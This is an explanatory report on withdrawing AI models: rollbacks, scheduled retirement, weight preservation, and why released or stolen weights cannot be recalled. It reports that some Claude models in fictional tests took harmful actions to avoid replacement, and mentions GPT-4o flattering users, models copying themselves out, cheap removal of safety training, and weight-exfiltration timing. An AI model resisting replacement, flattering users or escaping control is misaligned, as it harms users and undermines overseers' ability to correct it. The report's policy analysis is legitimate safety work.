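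The third change was a prompt instruction to keep the model's text short. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm, but when engineers later removed the prompt's lines one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one test showed a 3% drop in performance. They reverted the prompt at once. Anthropic now promises to run broad tests on every change to this prompt. For changes that might make the model less capable, it also promises gradual rollouts and soak periods, in which a change runs for a while before it spreads further.

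### Three cases where going back is not enough

The older version may share the flaw. Anthropic released the prompt about short answers on the same day as a new model, Opus 4.7, so a user who noticed worse code would naturally have blamed the model. Going back to Opus 4.6 wouldn't have helped, since the prompt lowered that model's score too. GPT-4o is a less clear example. The version that OpenAI restored in April 2025 flattered users less, but that August, in a statement quoted by Willison, OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Because a rollback removes only what the update added, a developer should first give the old version the test that exposed the fault, which may take an hour and could save a day.

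There may also be too few servers to run the older version. In the example above, the operators could reload the old weights on the same 1,000 machines because both versions needed equal computing power. If the new version answers twice as many requests per server, and use has grown to fill that capacity, the old version can handle only half the requests. The developer would have to find 1,000 more servers, limit each customer's use, or move some customers to the old version and leave the rest on the faulty one. None of these helps much in an emergency, so the developer can lose its ability to switch back when it gives away the spare machines, which may be weeks before anyone discovers a fault.

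Users may object to the change even when the developer considers it an improvement. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and the company soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It could do this quickly because it was still running the model for API customers. OpenAI (2026) explained that some users had needed more time to move their work, such as creative brainstorming, and preferred GPT-4o's style.

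This reversal was harmless, but users would apply the same pressure if the old model were dangerous. Fortune (2026) quotes a user who felt loved by GPT-4o, and attributes some of the objections to a later model's extra guardrails, which discouraged such attachments. The people most attached to a model may be among those it harms most, and they would be the first to get it back if a developer gave in to protests over a safety withdrawal.

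### Planned retirement

Developers retire most models on a schedule, announcing a date, recommending a replacement and refusing requests from that day. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains that requests to a retired model on its API return a "not found" error. Developers warn customers that replacements behave differently and need testing before they switch.

In November 2026, OpenAI promised more notice of retirement for its main API models than for variants and previews. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, sets a model's retirement date when the model launches.

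| Provider and type of model | Normal notice or lifetime |
|---|---|
| OpenAI API, generally available models | at least 6 months' notice |
| OpenAI API, specialised variants and image models | at least 3 months' notice |
| OpenAI API, previews | can be as short as 2 weeks |
| Anthropic, publicly released models | at least 60 days' notice |
| Microsoft, generally available models | retirement date 18 months after launch; existing customers only after 12 months |

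OpenAI and Microsoft reserve the right to retire models with less notice for safety, security or compliance reasons. Anthropic's notice period has shrunk from the six-month minimum in a 2025 edition of its *Model Deprecations*, which also guaranteed that each model would be available for at least a year.

Providers don't always give the notice they promise. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI told API customers that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. The models seem to belong in the six-month category, but customers got three months' notice, and OpenAI's list gives no safety or compliance reason. An older GPT-4o version got six months, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. Two weeks after the announcement, a developer complained about the short notice on OpenAI's community forum.

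After the protests in 2025, Sam Altman promised ample notice before any later removal of GPT-4o, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026). On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. By then only 0.1% of users chose it daily, which Fortune estimates at about 100,000 people. Some business customers kept it in their customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

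### Keeping the weights

A developer can undo a retirement as long as it has the weights. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its app, and to API customers on request, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The company chose Opus 3 because users and researchers were fond of it, and doesn't promise to do the same for other models. OpenAI's customers can sometimes arrange dedicated servers for a model after its shutdown date, so OpenAI evidently keeps at least some old weights.

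Storing a model costs far less than keeping it ready to serve. At an assumed $20 per terabyte per month, storing one copy of a 500 GB model costs $10 a month. Keeping it loaded on ten eight-chip servers at $2.50 per chip-hour costs about $1.75 million a year. Anthropic says it retires models because the cost of serving them grows roughly in proportion to their number.

Anthropic promises in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and from then on of every model in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. The promise covers only the weights, not full training checkpoints. To run an old model, someone would also have to keep the serving software working on newer chips.

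Anthropic's reasons include research, users' attachment to particular models, and the possibility, which it calls speculative, that models have morally relevant experiences. It also cites safety. In fictional test scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid replacement when they had no other option, and Anthropic hopes gentler retirements will make this less likely. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from fictional scenarios, and it isn't clear that promising to store a model would change what it does in them.

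### Deleting the last copy

If a developer deletes all its copies of a model's weights, it can restore the model only if someone else, such as a cloud partner, still has a copy. Training again from the same data would take months and produce a somewhat different model.

Confirming that every copy of a model has been deleted is difficult. OpenAI missed a checkpoint for six days even though it only had to lock away one family of models inside its own network. Encryption helps, because a developer that has encrypted every copy with one key can make them all useless by destroying the key. Until it destroys the key, it can still restore the model. OpenAI hasn't reported deleting the internal model it encrypted in July 2026.

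The mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *On model weight preservation* that Anthropic should break its promise to preserve a model's weights if the model is dangerous enough, for example because of its abilities in biological weapons or self-improvement. He thinks keeping the weights of such a model may be unacceptably reckless, because an outsider could steal them or the model could copy itself elsewhere.

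He is right that storing such a model is a risk for as long as the file exists. But deleting it also destroys evidence investigators would need to learn how the model became dangerous and whether its successors share the fault. And a developer whose security is too weak to protect one stored file may already have lost a copy. Deleting the original would then leave the thief with a model that defenders can no longer study. Deletion makes most sense early, before many people or machines have had access to the weights. Anthropic's written promise has no exception for a dangerous model, so unless the company adds one beforehand, it would have to decide during an emergency whether to break the promise.

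## Why released weights cannot be recalled

A developer that has published a model's weights doesn't know how many copies exist or who holds them, and can't reach most of them. Deleting every copy is hard even when they are all on the developer's own network.

### What a download transfers

Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets the weights, a small file describing the network's structure, and a list of the tokens the model reads and writes. They can then run the model offline with free software, without a key or an account. The developer can cut off a hosted model at points such as the customer's key and the routing layer, but for a downloaded copy these are either missing or controlled by the person running it.

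The developer can't repair a downloaded copy either. It can publish better weights, but as Tse and colleagues point out, these help only where the people running the model install them. Some will never hear of the new version, and anyone who finds the flaw useful will keep the old one.

Downloading a model's weights doesn't take long. Tencent released Hy3, a model with 299 billion parameters, on 2 July 2026. At one byte per parameter, the weights take about 40 minutes to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If Tencent had noticed a mistake after three hours, someone with that connection could already have had a complete copy.

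### Where the copies go

Hugging Face is the main site for publishing open weights. Hy3 was downloaded there about 11,800 times within two weeks, according to *Hugging Face Hub · Release Report* (2026). Models that run on cheaper hardware spread much further. Ornith, with 35 billion parameters, was downloaded 1.14 million times in 30 days, and a compressed version was downloaded another 1.79 million times. These counts are a poor guide to how many people have a copy, because automated systems fetch the same file repeatedly and a single download can serve a whole company.

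Compression (quantisation) stores each weight with fewer digits. Official compressed versions of Hy3 appeared within eleven days. In an extreme case, the company Prism ML compressed a 27-billion-parameter model to 1.125 bits per weight, cutting the file from 54 GB to about 4 GB. The model lost roughly 10% of its ability, according to the release report.

Other people publish modified versions of released weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with under $200 of computing. According to CFG's *Can open-weight models ever be safe*, Hugging Face already offers thousands of versions of advanced models with their safeguards deliberately removed. Tse and colleagues note that ordinary users can download such versions without having the skill to make them.

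Modified or compressed copies of the weights are harder to find. A host can detect an exact copy automatically by computing a short fingerprint of the file, but changing even one weight produces a different fingerprint.

Some people deliberately archive released models. A volunteer account on Hugging Face called *backups* holds copies of several, including the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1-0528. Its profile includes a request that Hugging Face not delete it.

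File-sharing networks such as BitTorrent do not need a central host. The software cuts the file into pieces, and everyone who downloads a piece also passes it on to others. Taking down a page that links to the file does not remove it from those computers. People also keep unlisted private copies on laptops, company servers and backup disks.

### The chance that every copy disappears

Suppose *n* people hold a copy of the weights and each independently deletes it with probability *p*. The chance that no copy survives is *p*ⁿ. With 1,000 holders who are each 99% likely to delete their copy, that chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, and ten copies survive on average.

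| People with a copy | Each deletes with probability 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% | 90% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 0.005% | 37% |

If 1,000 people have copies of a model, each of them would have to be 99.93% likely to delete it for there to be an even chance of eliminating the model. Few public campaigns get that much cooperation.

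The formula assumes that each person decides independently, which isn't realistic. A frightening accident or a law with heavy penalties would push most holders toward deleting their copies, which could raise the chance of complete deletion well above the figures in the table. But if even one archivist will never delete the file, that chance is zero.

More people can also end up with copies during a recall, because the news prompts them to download the model. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced that it would remove models made to imitate real people, and gave uploaders a short time before the removal. Users had already begun archiving the models, and the announcement sped this up. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes a chat group with hundreds of members who found the removed models and put them on Hugging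 Face. They also shared software that uploaded the models in batches.

### What happened when developers tried

Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, to approved researchers on 24 February 2023. A week later, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Meta sent websites takedown requests claiming copyright infringement, and at least one copy on GitHub went offline, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. By then the file was easy to get through several torrents, according to CyberScoop, and someone had proposed adding a torrent link to Meta's own GitHub page. Meta later published the weights of newer Llama models itself.

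In 2024 Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. Several people had already downloaded it and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. OctoAI, a company that ran open models for customers, was offering it under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", so a search for WizardLM would not have found it. In its post about the withdrawal, *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B*, OctoAI still invited readers to try the model.

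Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, had been public since 2022 when the company Runway removed it from its Hugging Face page in August 2024. Runway called this a "planned deprecation", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Stanford researchers had earlier found child abuse images in the model's training data and called an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. One of them, David Thiel, wanted such models withdrawn.

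The removal broke some software that looked for the model at its old address. dn6 advised affected users that copies already saved on a computer would still load and that other addresses would work too. Comfy-Org's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* offers a copy whose fingerprint matches the original. Almost a year later, a user asked on Hugging Face's forum why the original page no longer worked, and a reply linked to another page with the same content (aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*).

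Microsoft has had two more cases since. It published VibeVoice, which generates realistic speech, on 25 August 2025, and removed the code eleven days later after finding that people were using it in ways it hadn't intended (Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025)). But Microsoft's Hugging Face page continued to list the weights of a smaller version, with about 35,100 downloads (Microsoft's *VibeVoice*). The page doesn't list a larger version, but a member of the *backups* account maintains a copy.

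On 22 July 2026 Microsoft released Mage-Flow, another image generator (Microsoft (2026)). A user downloaded it around 30 July, before Microsoft took it down, and put an unmodified copy online (M-vdBerg, in *Mage-Flow*). M-vdBerg doesn't say why Microsoft took the model down, and promises to delete the copy if a rights holder asks. Deleting that copy wouldn't affect Comfy-Org's *Mage-Flow*, which offers the model in repackaged, compressed form.

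In all five cases, the model was still easy to find after its maker removed it. But none of the makers seems to have tried very hard to recall it, and in four cases there is no sign that the maker asked anyone else to delete a copy. Nobody has yet tested how well a recall would work if several governments backed it and people were afraid of the model.

### The argument for irreversibility

The reasoning behind the word "irreversible" has four steps:

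1. A copy works without its maker.
2. Anyone who has a copy can make more at almost no cost.
3. Within hours or days of a popular release, people the maker can't identify have copies.
4. Some of them will keep the model, whatever the maker wants.

The maker can't end the use of a model after releasing its weights, because each copy works on its own, copies are easy to make, and the maker usually doesn't know who has them. The maker may know if hardly anyone wanted the model, or if it gave the weights only to a few people under contract. Meta first released LLaMA that way, but the weights leaked about a week later.

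Most objections concern how many people keep using the model, not whether every copy disappears. A recall that ends 95% of a model's use might be well worth the effort if the danger comes from careless users. It does much less against a few determined attackers, who are the most likely to keep using the model.

Large models need expensive hardware, but a criminal group could pay to run one. A trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter fits on 16 H100s, which rent for $4.50 an hour each, or $72 an hour in total. Tse and colleagues conclude from the hardware requirement that the misuse risk from the largest open models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, but running such a model takes fewer resources than that description suggests. Adapting the model to a new purpose takes more computing and skill, and running thousands of agents at once costs far more, so hardware does limit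 the scale of misuse. That limit weakens as chips improve and people find better ways to compress models.

**Most users depend on a few hosts.** Removing a model from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face creates a "significant barrier" for many casual malicious users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Tse and colleagues consider such platforms, along with the companies that run models for others, the main remaining means of control. This control works best for the biggest models, because few people can run them at home and most use them through a hosting company. If those companies all agreed to stop offering a model, most of its customers would lose access within a day.

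Every host would have to agree to remove the weights, including hosts in other countries, and recognise modified copies under new names. Tse and colleagues add that the rules attached to an original model often disappear when people re-upload derivatives. Even if every host removed the weights, people could keep running their own copies.

Whether a developer can revoke a licence depends on its terms. Microsoft released Mage-Flow under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and redistribute the files and has no clause for revoking that permission. Meta's licence for LLaMA was restrictive, so Meta had a legal claim to put to GitHub. Such a claim can stop a company that fears being sued, but it has little effect on anonymous users.

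Ownership can also be unclear. After Runway first published Stable Diffusion 1.5, its partner Stability AI demanded that Hugging Face take the model down, calling it a leak of Stability's intellectual property. Hugging Face didn't know what the two companies had agreed, and it closed the matter when Stability withdrew the request (Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)*).

Even without a recall, an old model's share of total use shrinks as most users move to newer ones, but the model can remain available. Comfy-Org still offers Stable Diffusion 1.5, which it admits is several generations behind, partly so that people can test old software. The download figures in *The ATOM Report* (2026) suggest that open models from the United States stay relatively popular long after release.

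An old model also keeps the abilities it had on release day. Whether those abilities remain dangerous depends on what else has changed since then. The danger from a model that can find flaws in widely used software declines as companies fix the flaws, but knowledge that helps someone make a toxin doesn't become outdated in the same way.

**A technical lock could make copies expire.** The developer could encrypt the weights so that a chip can decrypt them only with a valid key, then stop issuing keys when it wants to withdraw the model. Tse and colleagues call such methods promising but not yet demonstrated at the scale of frontier models. Even if the lock worked, someone who extracted the decrypted weights from a single machine could publish an unlocked copy. A model that needs the developer's permission to run would also lose much of what people want from open weights.

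Other technical work tries to make safeguards survive tampering, so that a recall matters less. The results are weak so far. Tse and colleagues cite methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge, which researchers reversed by training the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leaving dangerous material out of the training data is ten times as effective against harmful retraining as adding defences afterwards, though it may also remove useful abilities. Users can still paste the missing information into a prompt.

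The most practical alternative to a recall is to delay publishing the weights. Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework with Tse's organisation, did this with its GLM-5.3 model in 2026. It let vetted security partners test the model first, then offered it through an API, and published the weights last. Until then, Z.AI could have withdrawn the model from everyone.

### Stolen weights

If a closed model's weights are stolen, the developer cannot recall them, just as it could not if it had published them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates theft as even more dangerous than open release, because closed models are more capable on average and a thief takes none of the precautions that a developer takes before publishing. The report found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but this is limited evidence that none has happened, since a careful thief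 would keep it secret.

If a thief keeps stolen weights secret, the police could in principle seize the single copy, whereas nobody could recover 10,000 public copies. But the developer may never learn that the secret copy exists, in which case the halt never gets past the noticing stage.

The size of the weights gives a developer some protection against theft. A trillion-parameter model's weights take up about 2 TB and can be copied out of a data centre in under four and a half hours at one gigabit per second. If the machines that hold them can together send out only 10 MB per second, the transfer takes more than two days, and the security team has that long to notice it. A thief who first compressed the file to a quarter of its size would need about 14 hours at that rate.

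The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that companies could make some security improvements quickly, but that securing hardware supply chains and buildings would probably take years. Research it cites suggests that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers.

### How open models limit a closed withdrawal

After a company withdraws a closed model, open models may soon provide the same abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the best closed models are less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks.

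If open models match closed ones after eight months, a company that permanently withdraws a closed model in its first week on sale keeps that level of ability from the public for about eight months. Withdrawing it after half a year gains only two months. Either delay is worth having because defenders could use it to fix vulnerable software, but an open model still follows, and it may lack the filters and monitoring that surrounded the closed one.

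In June 2026, the US government had Fable 5 and Mythos 5 withdrawn. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which SiliconANGLE (2026) described as a near-frontier open-weight model. Its weights were still to come that month, according to Raschka's *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*. Reports followed that the Trump administration might ban US companies from using Chinese models. Such a ban would restrict companies that obey US law, but not people in other countries or anyone who ignores the law.

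The gap between closed and open models on benchmarks may not match the gap in a particular dangerous skill. A closed model might be two years ahead at one kind of attack and level at another, and withdrawing it would then matter a great deal for the first. Governments can also change the gap. Beijing is reportedly considering limits on overseas access to its most capable systems, according to OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*. That could slow the spread of future models but would not affect those already published.

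### Weighing openness against permanence

Nobody in this debate disputes that release is permanent, but people disagree about how much that should count. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the risks as spreading "internationally and irreversibly" and treats misuse of open models as a problem that countries share. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk for models that aren't capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will accept.

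The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) similarly concluded in 2024 that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor the technology and act if models became more capable. That was sensible given the models of the time, but if monitoring shows that a published model is dangerous, the government can restrict later releases but cannot recall the copies already in circulation.

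Many reviewers judge a release by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. This is fair for a single release, since blocking a model that adds nothing new achieves nothing. But small additions build up. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 5% over the one before, the total rises by 63%, even though each release looked acceptable when its developer made the comparison.

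Advocates of open release say it lets outsiders check a developer's claims, researchers study a model's internal workings, and smaller companies adapt the model to languages and trades that the large developers ignore. They also say it lets users keep private data on their own machines. Hugging Face (2026) adds that governments can run models on domestic hardware under their own laws and depend less on foreign clouds. The company relied on an open model when it investigated the July attack.

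Permanence is also a benefit. Customers of Fable 5 lost access to it in a single evening because of a government letter, and a letter could not have done that to someone running an open model. This is a strong reason for a hospital or a foreign government to choose open weights. But the same permanence stops a government from taking a model away from a criminal.

Commercial interests are split the same way. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* lists Anthropic and OpenAI as favouring closed frontier models, and NVIDIA, Meta and Hugging Face as favouring open ones. NVIDIA sells the chips people need to run their own copies, and Hugging Face hosts the model files. The division isn't strict, since OpenAI published two open-weight models in August 2025.

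The disagreement is about whether a developer can tell before release how dangerous its model will be once other people have it. Tse and colleagues want developers to test the worst case by retraining their own models to cause harm, and to set lower limits for open models than for closed ones. My only objection is that this advice relies on the tests catching everything.

If the tests miss something and a model proves unacceptable after release, the developer's plan relies on hosts, warnings and other people's defences, because they can't undo the release.

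### What California meant by a full shutdown

California's lawmakers ran into this problem when they tried to require that developers be able to shut their models down. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have required developers to have the ability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before training any model that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost over $100 million to train. The bill passed both houses in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month.

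The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping a model's training, the model itself and all its derivatives, but it included the model and its derivatives only if they were "controlled by a developer". An unmodified copy counted as a derivative, so the duty didn't cover copies on strangers' computers. A developer that had published its weights could have completed a full shutdown by switching off its own servers, even while thousands of copies kept running elsewhere.

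This limit was reasonable, since requiring developers to stop other people's copies would have amounted to a ban on open release. The bill addressed the danger before release, by forbidding a developer to make a model publicly available if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. It would also have required developers to report the theft, accidental release or escape of weights to the state's Attorney General as a safety incident.

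Under the bill, someone who modified a published model would have become a developer, with their own shutdown duty, only if the changes took more than $10 million and 3 × 10²⁵ operations, so a person who removed the safeguards for $200 would have had no such duty.
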